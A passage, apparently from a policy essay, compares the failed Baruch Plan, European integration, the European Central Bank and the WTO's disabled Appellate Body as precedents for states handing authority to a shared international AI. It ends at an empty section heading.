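Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied on 19 June with a draft treaty that banned atomic weapons and required their destruction within three months. One committee would organise the exchange of scientific information, and another would study how to police the ban. At the same meeting, according to a cable from the Australian delegation to the United Nations (1946), Britain, Canada, China, Brazil and Mexico spoke in favour of the American plan.

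| | Acheson–Lilienthal | Baruch | Gromyko |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium mines | Authority owns them | Authority surveys and controls supply, private firms may mine | Governments keep them |
| Dangerous plants | Authority owns them | Authority owns or manages them | Governments keep them |
| American bombs | Given up at the end of a transition | Given up once controls work | Destroyed within three months |
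| Punishment | No fixed penalties | Swift penalties, no veto | Each country's own laws, veto stays |

The Soviet position then moved a little. In October a scientific adviser, Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, warned Moscow that its position looked weak because it seemed to oppose all verification. In November the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, asked Stalin to let him propose permanent international inspection, and Stalin agreed. But the inspectors would have worked within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The cables, which the historian David Holloway describes in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, show that Stalin and Molotov both followed the talks closely.

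Baruch pressed for a decision before the end of the year. On 20 December the Commission approved his plan in principle by 10 votes to 0. Poland abstained, and Gromyko withdrew from the discussion in protest (The Harvard Crimson, *Formula for US Atomic Control Approved*, 1946). Ten days later the Commission adopted its final report by 10 votes to 0, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. According to another cable from the Australian delegation (1946), Gromyko objected that the control system lay outside the Security Council and that limiting the veto amounted to rewriting the Charter, and he argued that a ban on atomic weapons should come first. The report went to the Security Council, where a Soviet veto could stop it.

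Truman called the ten-to-none vote "a tribute to the fairness of our proposal" in his *Letter Accepting Resignation of Bernard M. Baruch*. But the United States was the only one of the ten with a bomb to give up, and several of the others depended on America for their security. The vote is better evidence that weaker states will accept a common authority over a technology they lack than that the proposal was fair.

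### Who goes first

Gromyko's third objection, about the order of the steps, was the hardest to meet. The United States would give up its bombs only after the authority was working, whereas the Soviet Union wanted the bombs banned and destroyed before nations agreed on controls. Either order would have created a commitment problem of the kind Fearon describes, because one side would have been exposed for years with no guarantee that the other would finish.

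Under the order of steps the Soviet Union proposed, the United States would destroy its bombs while a committee was still discussing how to catch cheats. If the Soviet Union then built a bomb in secret, the Americans would have none to respond with. They had also brought most of their soldiers home from Europe, where the Soviet army was much larger, and they counted on the bomb to make up the difference. Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, but to accept his proposal, Truman would have had to believe that no secret programme existed and that Stalin would later let inspectors look for one.

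The order of steps in the American plan left the Soviet Union vulnerable, because the Soviets would have to reveal their uranium deposits early, while American factories kept making bombs. Wallace compared the talks to a card game in which the Soviets held only two cards, the state of their research and the size of their uranium reserves, and the Americans wanted to see both before deciding whether to keep playing. Zaidi and Dafoe call this arrangement a "hidden U.S. veto", because the United States could have quit halfway and lost little.

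The Soviets could reasonably fear that a survey of their mines and plants would also serve as a list of targets. Several American generals, and at one point the philosopher Bertrand Russell, favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it had a bomb. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed an ultimatum that the United States would bomb Soviet atomic plants unless Moscow accepted the Baruch Plan. To accept the American order of steps, Stalin would have had to believe that Washington would ignore such advice and keep its promise several years later, when Truman might no longer be president.

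The sequence of steps the Americans proposed also carried some risk for them. Oppenheimer and his colleagues acknowledged that any knowledge the United States shared could help a rival build a bomb sooner. The rival would keep that knowledge even if the United States later stopped sharing.

The threshold from the last section shows how much the order matters. Suppose a working agreement is worth 10 to each side, and refusing is worth 7 to the United States and 5 to the Soviet Union. If the deal collapses halfway, the side that went first loses 30 and the other loses 1. The numbers are invented, but the pattern does not depend much on them.

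| Order of steps | Confidence the US needs | Confidence the USSR needs |
|---|---|---|
| Controls first (American order) | 73% | 88% |
| Ban first (Soviet order) | 93% | 55% |
| Small alternating steps, each risking 5 | 80% | 67% |

Each government preferred the order that required it to trust the other less. American planners had considered stages since November 1945, but a compromise of small, alternating steps was difficult because some steps were hard to make small. The United States had only about seven bombs in early 1946, when one group of its war planners assumed 196, so even a partial handover might have revealed how weak it was. The first useful inspection of the Soviet Union would have shown foreigners where its mines and plants were. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that any inspection scheme could have given the Americans enough information without seeming like a mortal threat to Moscow.

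Someone also has to decide when one stage has ended and the next should begin. According to a United Nations record of a later debate, the plan that the General Assembly eventually approved gave this job to the Atomic Energy Commission. A neutral judge could have helped, but Skobel'tsyn expected any international body to be American in practice. The Soviets complained that the American plan "postponed everything essential", in the words of a parliamentary paper in the National Library of New Zealand.

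### Whether the offer was sincere

The many people who shaped the American offer wanted different things. Zaidi and Dafoe find every indication that the drafters of the Acheson–Lilienthal report believed in it. Baruch's commitment is more doubtful. Most historians, on their reading, think that he was at best weakly committed, and that he and his team preferred no deal to further concessions because they expected America to dominate atomic weapons for decades. The historian Shane Maddock goes further and treats the plan as a propaganda ploy. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *The Baruch Plan*, by contrast, introduces it as "an early, serious attempt" at control. But the committee was then preparing for new arms talks with Moscow, for which a serious precedent was useful.

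Truman's intentions are the hardest to judge. He was interested enough to let the proposal go forward, but by the middle of 1946 he had concluded that concessions would not restrain the Soviet Union. The United States exploded two test bombs in the Pacific that July, weeks after Baruch's speech. Neither government made a sacrifice, such as pausing its own programme, that might have convinced the other it was sincere.

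The Soviet counterproposal was probably no more sincere. Historians think Moscow expected the Americans to reject it and valued it mainly as propaganda. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would never have given up his bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his. A retired diplomat's memory is weak evidence, but Gromyko's account is consistent with the Soviet crash programme to build a bomb.

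The original Acheson–Lilienthal report, which did not raise the dispute over the veto, would have been easier for the Soviets to accept. But Zaidi and Dafoe think the plan faced so many obstacles that better diplomacy alone would not have saved it. They think success would have required a much larger change, such as equal military power on both sides, far greater fear of an arms race, or a different Soviet leader. They warn against drawing too much from the outcome, since this is a single case and historians know much less about the Soviet side than about the American side.

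American leaders also misjudged their outside option. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, usually said that the Soviets would need twenty years to build a bomb. His estimate relied partly on a secret effort to buy up the world's uranium, so few people could challenge it. The scientific advisers Vannevar Bush and James Conant had warned in 1944 that others could catch up within four years. The first Soviet test came in August 1949. If Truman had expected a test that soon, the value of refusing might have looked more like 4 than 7. With small alternating steps, he would then have needed 60% confidence instead of 80%. A better forecast would not have helped with Stalin, who was sure he could catch up.

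In *Cold War to Code War*, the campaign group ControlAI draws the lesson that countries resist giving up sovereignty even when doing so would be best for humanity. Sovereignty was at stake, since Stalin opposed foreign inspectors on Soviet soil for any purpose, but there is little evidence that national pride decided the matter. Both governments had ordinary security reasons to refuse, and even a proposal that fully respected Soviet sovereignty would have left Stalin without a bomb.

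### The smaller bargain that followed

The UN dissolved its Atomic Energy Commission in 1952. The International Atomic Energy Agency opened in 1957 with far less power than the authority Baruch proposed would have had. It inspects reactors and enrichment plants, but governments kept ownership of them, an arrangement the Acheson–Lilienthal Report had considered hopeless.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, gave the inspectors much more to do. Countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) may keep their weapons. All other members promise never to acquire any and must accept IAEA inspection of their nuclear material. In return, they get access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that everyone will negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

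In effect, the treaty got around the problem of sequence by setting no date for the nuclear powers to disarm. The states without bombs agreed not to build them, and more than half a century later the nuclear powers still have theirs. Those powers have voluntarily allowed some inspections of their civilian plants. The treaty suited the United States and the Soviet Union much better than either plan of 1946, because each kept its arsenal and gained a barrier against new rivals. The two countries drafted much of it together.

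The weaker states had reasons to sign too. A country that gave up the bomb could hope that its neighbours would do the same, and many already had the protection of a nuclear ally. Nearly every country eventually joined, although India, Pakistan and Israel never did. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that there might be fifteen to twenty-five nuclear powers by the 1970s, but today there are nine. The treaty is probably part of the reason, though its effect is hard to separate from that of the alliances.

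The consultants were partly right about inspection. For decades the IAEA mainly checked material that governments declared, and it missed a large secret programme in Iraq until after the Gulf War of 1991. Many countries have since accepted broader inspections. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Fewer states might have joined without a right to leave, but that right let a member develop much of what it needed for a bomb under the treaty and then withdraw.

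In *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026), a blogger who writes as Signore Galilei suggests that for AI too, partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a single powerful monopoly. The nuclear record supports this up to a point, but partial enforcement was feasible there because it left the strongest states' weapons alone. A shared AI meant to restrain those states could not do that.

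### What carries over to AI

The problem of who must act first applies most directly to AI. A leading country that had to open its AI laboratories or hand over computing power first would worry about secret projects elsewhere, while a rival that had to go first would worry that the leader would learn its secrets and then withdraw. Disclosure may be even more dangerous with AI than with atomic energy, because someone who copies a trained AI system's files has the system itself, whereas an inspector does not acquire a uranium plant by visiting one.

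Nuclear and AI facilities are both visible, to different degrees. The largest AI systems need huge data centres that use a great deal of electricity and are hard to hide from satellites, but nobody can see from outside what the chips are doing. Baruch's rule that only the authority may run a dangerous plant works if outsiders can recognise one. A data centre can switch from training a military system to recommending films within a day, so inspectors would need to examine the computing work itself, which could expose the secrets that governments and companies most want to protect.

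Safe and dangerous uses may also be harder to separate in AI than in atomic energy. Baruch accepted that the line between them in atomic energy would move as science advanced, and denaturing shows how easily planners can build a treaty around a technical fix that does not exist. Businesses already use AI routinely, so a broad monopoly on it would disrupt far more of the economy than a uranium monopoly would have in 1946, when hardly anyone used atomic power.

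Private firms would complicate a similar offer to control AI. Truman's government owned its bombs and the plants that made them, so it could at least promise to hand them over. Zaidi and Dafoe note that private companies now develop most AI. A president who wanted to place it under a common authority would first have to take control of it, by law or by purchase, and both shareholders and generals would object. If the authority had to know more about AI than anyone else, as Baruch wanted for atomic energy, it would also have to outbid those companies for researchers and chips.

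The last difference is that a country gains little from more bombs once it can survive a nuclear attack and strike back, which helped the nuclear powers live with one another's arsenals. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more AI stops being useful. An AI treaty as unequal as the Non-Proliferation Treaty could therefore be harder to sustain, since the countries outside the privileged group might fall further behind every year they kept their promise.

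## The European Union: states that did hand over authority

On 9 May 1950, four years after the United States offered to place atomic energy under international control, the French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, made a similar offer for coal and steel. He proposed a common authority over the two industries, which had armed France and Germany against each other. Germany had invaded France, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg almost exactly ten years earlier. Those four countries and Italy joined West Germany in a community whose officials could overrule them. The members of what became the European Union have since handed over trade policy, much of their competition law and, in most cases, their currencies.

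### Coal and steel

The European Union's *Schuman declaration May 1950* quotes Schuman as saying that pooling production would "change the destinies" of regions that had long made munitions. He wanted a new authority whose decisions would bind France, Germany and any other country that joined, according to the translation from the European integration archive CVCE (1997).

The six governments set up this High Authority in 1951 through the *Treaty Establishing the European Coal and Steel Community*. It had nine members, and the treaty forbade them to take instructions from any government. They decided by majority vote and could tax and fine coal and steel firms, forbid subsidies and act against cartels. But their powers covered only two industries, and the treaty was to expire after fifty years. Firms and governments could appeal to a court, and the most drastic measures needed the consent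 of national ministers. In 1959, when Europe had far too much coal, the High Authority asked the ministers to approve production quotas, and they refused.

France and West Germany both had poor alternatives to joining the European Coal and Steel Community. The occupying powers still limited how much steel West Germany could make, and an international body decided how much of the Ruhr's coal it had to export. By joining, West Germany gave up control it mostly did not have, and French mines came under the same rules as its own. France expected the Americans to lift the limits on German industry eventually, and its steelworks needed German coal. To keep some control over the Ruhr, France had to accept the same control over Lorraine. West Germany in effect gave up some of its future strength in advance, the remedy Fearon mentions for a rising state.

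Britain stayed out. Its Labour government, which had just nationalised the coal mines and was about to nationalise steel, saw no reason to hand either industry to foreign officials. Britain was not under occupation, so it had much less to lose by refusing.

### A court that put European law first

In 1957 the same six countries founded the European Economic Community, a much broader common market. Its treaty didn't specify what should happen if a member later passed a law that contradicted it. The answer came from a dispute over an electricity bill. According to an opinion by the court's Advocate General, available on the legal database Lexploria, a Milan lawyer named Flaminio Costa refused to pay 1,925 lire to Italy's new state electricity company. Costa had owned shares in one of the companies Italy had nationalised, and he argued that the nationalisation broke the treaty.

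Italy's Constitutional Court had ruled earlier in 1964 that a newer Italian law prevailed over the treaty. The European Court of Justice ruled the opposite in *Flaminio Costa v ENEL* (1964). It held that states had accepted a "permanent limitation of their sovereign rights" by joining, and that no later national law could undo it, according to the extract in *Flaminio Costa v ENEL (Procedure)*. Mańko (2024), in *Costa v Enel judgment*, counts this doctrine, known as *primacy*, as part of the constitutional core of EU law, together with *direct effect*, which lets individuals rely on European law in their national courts.

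No government had explicitly agreed to the primacy of European law. EUR-Lex's *Precedence of European law* notes that it is still not in the text of the treaties, though governments endorsed it in a declaration attached to a later treaty. The judges inferred it from the purpose of the agreement, so the members had delegated more than they had written down. A state that gave a shared AI the power to interpret a treaty would risk doing the same.

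Governments put up with the doctrine partly because they still controlled what went into European law. In 1965 President de Gaulle withdrew France from the Community's meetings for half a year, largely to stop ministers from taking more decisions by majority vote. The others gave in, and for about two decades any government could in practice block a law that it said affected its very important interests. In *The Transformation of Europe* (1991), the legal scholar Joseph Weiler argued that states accepted laws they could not escape because each could veto them beforehand.

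The member states gave up much of their veto only in 1987, when it was holding up hundreds of measures for a single market. Most EU laws now pass if 55% of the governments, representing 65% of the population, vote in favour. The members had accepted a court's authority more than twenty years before they agreed that the others could outvote them on most economic matters.

### How a government can gain by tying its own hands

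The states discussed so far delegated authority in order to bind one another. A government can also gain by binding itself, even if it has no rivals.

Suppose a government loses points equal to the square of the inflation rate, so that it loses 9 points at 3% inflation, but gains 6 points for each percentage point of inflation that people did not expect. It gains because workers have already agreed their wages, so a surprise rise in prices makes them cheaper to employ and firms hire more.

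| Inflation people expect | Inflation the government chooses | Result for the government |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0 |
| 0% | 3% | 18 − 9 = +9 |
| 3% | 3% | −9 |
| 3% | 0% | −18 |

If people believe the government's promise of 0% inflation, the government does best by breaking it. But workers can work this out, so they expect 3% and demand higher wages. The government's best choice is then 3%, because holding prices steady would cause a recession. It ends up with −9, with prices rising and no extra jobs. If someone else controlled inflation and was sure to keep it at 0%, people would expect 0% and the government would get 0, which is 9 points better than when it had the choice itself.

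The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott called this problem *time inconsistency* in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). The best policy to announce is no longer the best policy once people have acted on the announcement. One of their examples is a government that says it will not protect houses on a flood plain. People build there anyway, because they know the government will pay for dams once the houses are up. Robert Barro and David Gordon worked out the case of inflation in more detail in 1983, and the inflation example above is a simple version of their model. They showed that a government that worries about its reputation can solve part of the problem without giving up any authority.

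One common remedy is to give the decision to an independent central bank. The economist Bennett McCallum objected in 1995 that this only moves the problem, because a government tempted to break its promise is also tempted to overrule the bank. His objection seems right where parliament can change the bank's law by a simple majority. A bank founded by treaty is harder to overrule, since every member has to agree to change the treaty. In that case, the weak right to exit is part of what the state gains by joining.

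There is some evidence that central bank independence works. Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers found in 1993 that rich countries with more independent central banks had lower inflation over several decades, and no worse growth or unemployment. This doesn't show that independence caused the low inflation, because countries whose voters hate inflation may choose both an independent central bank and other policies that keep inflation low.

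### The European Central Bank

Euro area countries have delegated all their monetary policy to the European Central Bank (ECB), which opened in 1998. The ECB sets interest rates and controls the money supply for 21 countries, the latest being Bulgaria, which joined in January 2026. Its Governing Council consists of a six-member board and the heads of the national central banks. The council decides by majority, and no government has a vote or a veto.

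The treaty gives the bank one main goal, stable prices. The bank must also support the EU's general economic policies, but only where this doesn't conflict with that goal. Nobody on the Council may seek or take instructions from a government or an EU institution, and governments promise not to try to influence them. Board members serve eight years and cannot be reappointed, so they can't win another term by pleasing the politicians who chose them. Only the Court of Justice can remove a board member early, for serious misconduct or inability to do the job.

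The bank's authority also has limits. It cannot tax anyone, lend to governments or buy bonds directly from them. It has to explain its decisions to the European Parliament, which cannot give it orders.

In the treaty, governments made stable prices the bank's goal but didn't define the term, so the bank had to decide how to measure its own success. It first chose inflation below 2%, then below but close to 2%, and since 2021 it has aimed for 2%.

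The ECB has missed its inflation target in both directions. The theory of time inconsistency predicts too much inflation, but in the mid-2010s there was too little, and the ECB bought huge amounts of government bonds from investors to push it up. In October 2022, after the pandemic and the Russian invasion of Ukraine, inflation reached 10.6%. Governments complained about both misses but did not take the bank's powers back. The European Commission's *Standard Eurobarometer 105* (2026), a survey conducted in March and April, found that 74% of EU citizens support the single currency, as many as at any time since euro notes and coins appeared in 2002.

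The ECB is probably the closest existing precedent for a shared AI that follows a written goal and ignores the wishes of the governments that set it up. States have accepted such an agent when humans run it. But the ECB has a narrow goal, and anyone can check its results in the monthly inflation figures. An AI told to keep the peace or divide resources fairly would have no such measure. The bank's leaders also step down after eight years. Member states could agree to replace a shared AI just as often, but they would have to agree on the replacement.

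### What Germany asked for in return

Germany had more to lose from the euro than any other member. Its central bank, the Bundesbank, was already independent and had a strong record on inflation. The other currencies were tied to the mark, so France and Italy in effect had to follow interest rates that German officials set for German conditions. France and Italy wanted a common bank because it would give them a say in setting rates. Germany would give up control over its neighbours' money as well as its own.

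Historians disagree about why Germany accepted monetary union. In a popular account, Chancellor Helmut Kohl traded the mark for French consent to German reunification. The timing only partly supports this. A committee published a plan for monetary union in April 1989, seven months before the Berlin Wall fell, but Kohl did not agree to a date for negotiating the treaty until that December. He also believed that a larger Germany would worry its neighbours less if it were tied to them, which resembles the strategic restraint that Ikenberry describes. German exporters would also gain from sharing a currency with Italy, which could then no longer devalue.

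In return, Germany largely wrote the terms. The president of the Bundesbank chaired the committee that drafted the new bank's statute. The new bank was at least as independent as the Bundesbank, and its statute was much harder to change. The treaty forbade the bank to finance governments and exempted members from liability for each other's debts. Countries had to bring down their deficits and inflation before they could join. The bank's headquarters went to Frankfurt.

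Germany did not get extra votes. The head of the Bundesbank has one vote, the same as the governor from Malta, and since 2015 has had to sit out voting one month in five because the five largest economies share four votes. Germany settled for control over the central bank's goal without control over its decisions. This is encouraging for a shared AI, since a strong state that cares most about the system's goal might accept equal treatment once that goal is set.

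Germany also wanted strict limits on government deficits, but finance ministers kept the power to enforce them. In 2003 Germany and France broke the limit, and their fellow ministers suspended the enforcement procedure against them. The ECB, which did not need the ministers' permission, kept setting interest rates that neither country could change.

### National identity stayed where it was

Governments could evidently delegate authority before their people felt European, since the Coal and Steel Community began only six years after the war. Political scientists later described public opinion in those decades as a *permissive consensus*, meaning that most people had no strong views on integration and left it to their leaders.

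Seventy-five years later, EU citizens are still far more attached to their own countries than to the EU. In the European Commission's detailed tables for the 2026 survey, 92% felt attached to their country and 62% to the EU. The gap was wider for those who felt "very" attached, at 52% for their country and 16% for the EU. In Germany, 89% felt attached to their country and 65% to the EU. Three quarters of EU citizens felt they were citizens of the EU, matching the highest share since the question was first asked in 2010, but only 29% said "definitely". The Robert Schuman Foundation's *Europeans caught between trust and the need for protection* sums up this attitude as "yes, but not exactly".

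Attachment to one's country and attachment to the EU do not seem to compete much. Almost everyone in Denmark (99%) and Greece (98%) feels attached to their country, but 78% of Danes also feel attached to the EU and only 38% of Greeks do. Attachment to the EU also does not determine which countries stay in it. Britain has left and Greece has not, although a slightly larger share of Britons (42%) feel attached to the EU.

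States therefore handed over authority while their citizens kept their national identities, and perhaps some European feeling followed. Trust depends even less on identity. The European Commission reports that 51% of EU citizens trust the EU and 37% trust their national government, although they feel much more attached to their countries. Nobody is likely to feel attached to a shared AI, but people may be willing to trust a common authority they do not identify with, at least if they think it is useful. In a separate survey for the European Parliament, 74% said their country benefits from membership, and 40% named peace and security as a main benefit (The Brussels Times' *Confidence in EU stability rises, but global pessimism grows among Europeans*).

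But governments mostly delegated matters that people do not associate with the nation, such as tariffs, product standards and interest rates. When they went further, the public was less willing to accept it. In 1992, Danish voters rejected the treaty that created the euro, and they approved it only after Denmark won the right to keep its own currency. French and Dutch voters rejected a European constitution in 2005. In 2015, a majority of ministers voted to distribute 120,000 asylum seekers among the member states. Hungary voted against the plan, challenged it in court and lost, and still took none of them. This binding decision about who may live in a country was much harder to enforce than one about steel subsidies.

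### Where states kept the last word

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court has never fully accepted that European judges decide how much power Germany has delegated. In May 2020 it ruled on the ECB's main bond-buying programme, which the European Court of Justice had approved in 2018 and under which the central banks had bought more than €2 trillion of bonds. The German judges found by seven votes to one that their government and parliament had violated the constitution by failing to challenge the programme, according to Freshfields' *The ECB's bond purchase programme in the crosshairs* (2020). In *BVerfG, Judgment of the Second Senate of 05 May 2020* (2020), they called the Court of Justice's review of whether the purchases were proportionate "not comprehensible" and held that the European court had exceeded its powers.

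It was the first time the German court had declared acts of EU institutions not binding in Germany, according to Just Money. The Bundesbank would have to stop buying bonds after three months unless the ECB showed it had weighed the economic side effects. The Court of Justice replied that it alone could decide whether an EU institution had broken EU law, and the President of the Commission said much the same, according to European Sources Online's *BVerfG Judgment regarding ECB’s Public Sector Purchase Programme (PSPP)*. The ECB (2020) said on the day of the ruling that it remained committed to its mandate.

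The ruling changed little in practice. The ECB let the German authorities see documents that explained its reasoning, the German parliament declared itself satisfied that July, and the Bundesbank kept buying bonds. One reading is that Germany backed down, but the ruling also showed that the EU's strongest member still has a court that claims the right to decide when a common authority has gone too far. A state that joined a shared AI might well want its own courts to keep such a right, but if every member's courts used it freely, the AI's decisions would not bind anyone.

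Britain went further and left the EU in January 2020, after its voters chose to leave by 52% to 48% in June 2016. Neither the other members nor the Court of Justice tried to stop it. Since 2009 the EU treaties have let any member withdraw after giving notice, usually of two years. The "permanent limitation" in Costa's case therefore binds a state only while it is a member, though during that time the state may not choose which rules to obey.

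Leaving the EU was legally simple but expensive. Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility, an official forecaster, expects the country to be about 4% less productive in the long run than if it had stayed. Northern Ireland still follows many EU rules on goods, because the alternative was a customs border with Ireland. According to the Bertelsmann Stiftung's *10 Years After the Brexit Referendum* (2026), satisfaction with democracy, the economy and the country's direction has fallen sharply in Britain since the vote. The pandemic and higher energy prices must account for some of that fall.

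Britain also had the advantage of its own currency, which Greece lacked. In the summer of 2015, while Greece's government was arguing with its creditors, the ECB capped emergency lending to Greek banks, and the banks closed for three weeks. Greek voters rejected the creditors' terms in a referendum, but their government accepted similar terms about a week later. The treaty lets Greece leave the EU, but by then leaving the euro would have meant printing a new currency while the banks were shut. A country that had let a shared AI run its power grid or air defences for twenty years could be in a similar position.

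The members never handed over their armed forces, and most tax and foreign policy decisions still need unanimity. They came close to sharing an army in 1952, when the six coal and steel countries signed a treaty to create one. France had proposed it, but the French parliament refused to ratify the treaty in 1954. By then Stalin had died and the Korean War had ended, so refusing looked less dangerous. Today 81% of EU citizens support a common defence and security policy, but people can favour that without wanting a foreign general to command their soldiers. Governments have so far agreed to up to €150 billion in joint loans for weapons.

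### American protection and shared democracy

A sceptic can object that Europeans delegated so much because the United States already guaranteed their security. American troops in Germany protected France from the Soviet Union and from any German threat, so France could let Germany grow richer without fearing that it would use the money to invade. In Grieco's formula, the weight each side gave to the other's gains fell close to zero. The United States also pushed for integration and tied its aid to European cooperation. No outside power could offer the United States and China similar protection from each other while they set up a shared AI.

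I think most of this objection stands, but American protection cannot be the whole explanation. Japan and South Korea have had American troops and alliances for just as long, and they have never built a joint body like the High Authority. European integration also deepened after the Soviet threat disappeared. In 1990 the political scientist John Mearsheimer predicted that Europe would return to its old rivalries if the superpowers withdrew, but the Americans stayed, so his theory never got a fair test.

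The sceptics' view may now be tested. In the 2026 survey, 73% of EU citizens had a negative view of the United States, up 14 points in about six months, and 80% were worried about the EU's security. If less American protection led Europeans to stop trusting each other, the sceptics would be right. So far, though, support for a common defence policy is as high as it has been in two decades.

An authority like the EU's would be harder to sustain if its members were not all democracies. The Court of Justice has no police, so it relies on national judges to apply its rulings and on governments to obey those judges. A government that controls its courts need not obey them. Spain and Portugal could join only after their dictatorships had ended. When Poland's government began to discipline judges for their rulings, the Court of Justice ordered it in 2021 to pay €1 million a day, and the Commission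 deducted the money from Poland's EU funds. The United States and China do not depend on payments that a common authority could withhold in this way.

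## The WTO's appeal court: a leading power withdraws its consent

The World Trade Organization (WTO) has 166 members, many of them not democracies, and no funds to withhold from those that disobey. Yet its appeal court, the Appellate Body, could rule against the United States from 1995 and against China from 2001, and neither country could veto a ruling. The court lost the ability to hear new appeals in December 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of new judges.

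### How trade rulings became binding

Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the treaty that preceded the WTO, panels of experts heard trade disputes, but a panel's report had legal force only if every member, including the loser, accepted it. In 1993 and 1994 the European Community blocked two reports against its restrictions on imported bananas. The governments that founded the WTO reversed the rule: a report now takes effect unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. Because a single government could no longer block a mistaken report, they also created the Appellate Body to correct the panels' errors of law.

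The United States pushed hard for this. According to the Office of the US Trade Representative's *Report on the Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization* (2020), it insisted on an effective way to settle disputes so that it would get everything it had bargained for. The other governments agreed because they hoped a reliable court would make the United States sue them instead of using Section 301, a US law that lets it put tariffs on countries whose trade policies it considers unfair. This arrangement was close to what Ikenberry calls strategic restraint.

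Some in Washington worried from the start. Bob Dole, the Republican leader in the Senate, supported the treaty in 1994 after President Clinton agreed to back a commission of American judges that would review rulings against the United States. If the commission found three rulings unjustified within five years, Congress could vote on leaving. Congress never set up the commission.

### From complaint to retaliation

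In March 2002 President George W. Bush put tariffs of up to 30% on imported steel, and the European Union, Japan and several other members complained. A complainant must first hold talks with the defendant. If the talks fail, it can ask for a panel. The defendant can refuse the first request but not the second. In November 2026, for example, the United States turned down Brazil's first request for a panel on new American duties of 25% and 12.5%, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026).

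In the steel case, the panel established the facts, applied the treaty to them and ruled against the United States, which appealed. The Appellate Body had seven members, who served four-year terms that could be renewed once. Three of them heard each case and had at most 90 days to rule. They could change the panel's legal conclusions but not its findings of fact. In November 2003 they upheld the panel's main conclusion.

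A country that loses should change its policy within a reasonable time. If it does not, the winner can ask permission to retaliate, usually with tariffs on the loser's goods, and arbitrators can limit the tariffs to the harm done. The European Union had already listed about $2.2 billion of American goods for retaliation, and Bush lifted the steel tariffs that December, after about twenty months. The United States owed nothing for them because WTO remedies apply only to the future.

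The WTO therefore established the facts and ruled on disputes, but left the winning country to enforce the ruling. This favoured large economies. In 2007 Antigua won the right to impose $21 million a year in trade retaliation over American limits on online gambling, but years later it was still waiting for a settlement.

### How the United States stopped the court

Rulings took effect almost automatically, but appointing a judge still required every member's consent. The Obama administration used this rule to deny second terms to Jennifer Hillman, an American, in 2011 and to Seung Wha Chang, a South Korean whose rulings it disliked, in 2016. It then let the members fill both seats. From 2017 the Trump administration blocked every appointment. *U.S. Refusal to Appoint Members Renders WTO Appellate Body Unable to Hear* (2020) recounts how two more terms expired on 10 December 2019, leaving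 one judge when an appeal needs three. The Biden administration continued the block, and all seven seats are now empty.

A country that loses before a panel can still appeal. The panel's report cannot take effect until the appeal ends, and because the court has no judges, the appeal never ends. Trade lawyers call this an "appeal into the void", and the WTO's legal director had counted 25 by September 2026, according to Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026). In September 2020 a panel found that American tariffs on Chinese goods broke the rules. The United States appealed to the court it had disabled and kept the tariffs, as Do Hyun-jung (2026) describes in South Korea's *Herald Business*. Indonesia did the same in 2022 after the European Union won a case against Indonesia's ban on exporting nickel ore. By emptying the court,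 the United States in effect gave every losing country its old veto back, even in cases that the United States wins.

### The American complaints and the replies

The trade representative's report argues that the judges had authority only to apply the rules members had agreed to, but repeatedly created obligations nobody had accepted. According to the report, "a rule imposed by three individuals sitting in Geneva" has no legitimacy without the approval of the American government or Congress.

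Some of the complaints are about procedure. From 2011 the Appellate Body routinely missed the 90-day deadline, and some appeals took more than a year. It let judges finish cases after their terms had ended and paid them for it. It reviewed findings of fact and gave opinions on questions it did not need to answer. It told panels to follow its earlier rulings unless they had "cogent reasons" not to, a phrase that appears in no WTO agreement.

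Much of this is true. The treaty allows no exceptions to the 90-day limit, and *Understanding the Crisis in Geneva*, Kucik's study of 25 years of disputes, found that the Appellate Body relied heavily on precedent. Its defenders reply that it had few resources and vague texts to work with, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The World Trade Organization’s (WTO’s) Appellate Body*. The rule that let judges finish their cases dated from 1996, and the United States did not object to it for two decades. Exporters would also gain little from a court that read the same clause differently each time.

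The rulings on *trade remedies* probably mattered more. These are extra duties that a country puts on imports it considers unfairly cheap or subsidised, or on imports that arrive in a sudden surge, as Bush claimed about steel. One American method for calculating dumping, which means selling abroad for less than at home, is called *zeroing*. Suppose a foreign firm charges $100 for a machine at home and sells two in America, one for $80 and one for $120. Its average price in America is also $100, so on average it has not dumped. With zeroing, American officials count the cheap sale as $20 of dumping and the expensive one as zero instead of minus $20, so they find $20 of dumping on $200 of sales and can charge a 10% duty.

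The Appellate Body repeatedly ruled against zeroing. The anti-dumping agreement never mentions the method, but it requires a "fair comparison" of prices. The United States replied that the agreement also requires judges to accept a national method if the text permits more than one reading, but the judges held that it permitted only one. Some panels had sided with the United States. When the Appellate Body overruled one of them in 2008, it introduced its demand for "cogent reasons".

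The quarrel over the words "public body" was about China. WTO rules restrict subsidies "by a government or any public body". The United States thinks this covers any firm that a government controls, such as a state-owned steelmaker that sells cheaply to a carmaker. In 2011 the Appellate Body held that a public body must have governmental authority, so state ownership alone was not enough. This made American duties against Chinese subsidies harder to defend. Governments wrote the rules years before China joined the WTO, and they had probably given little thought to state-owned industry on China's scale.

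A blunter reply, *Statement on USTR Report on the Appellate Body* (2020), accuses the US trade representative's office of chronically breaking WTO rules itself. Even if this is true, it would not show that the judges kept to their mandate.

### What the wins and losses show

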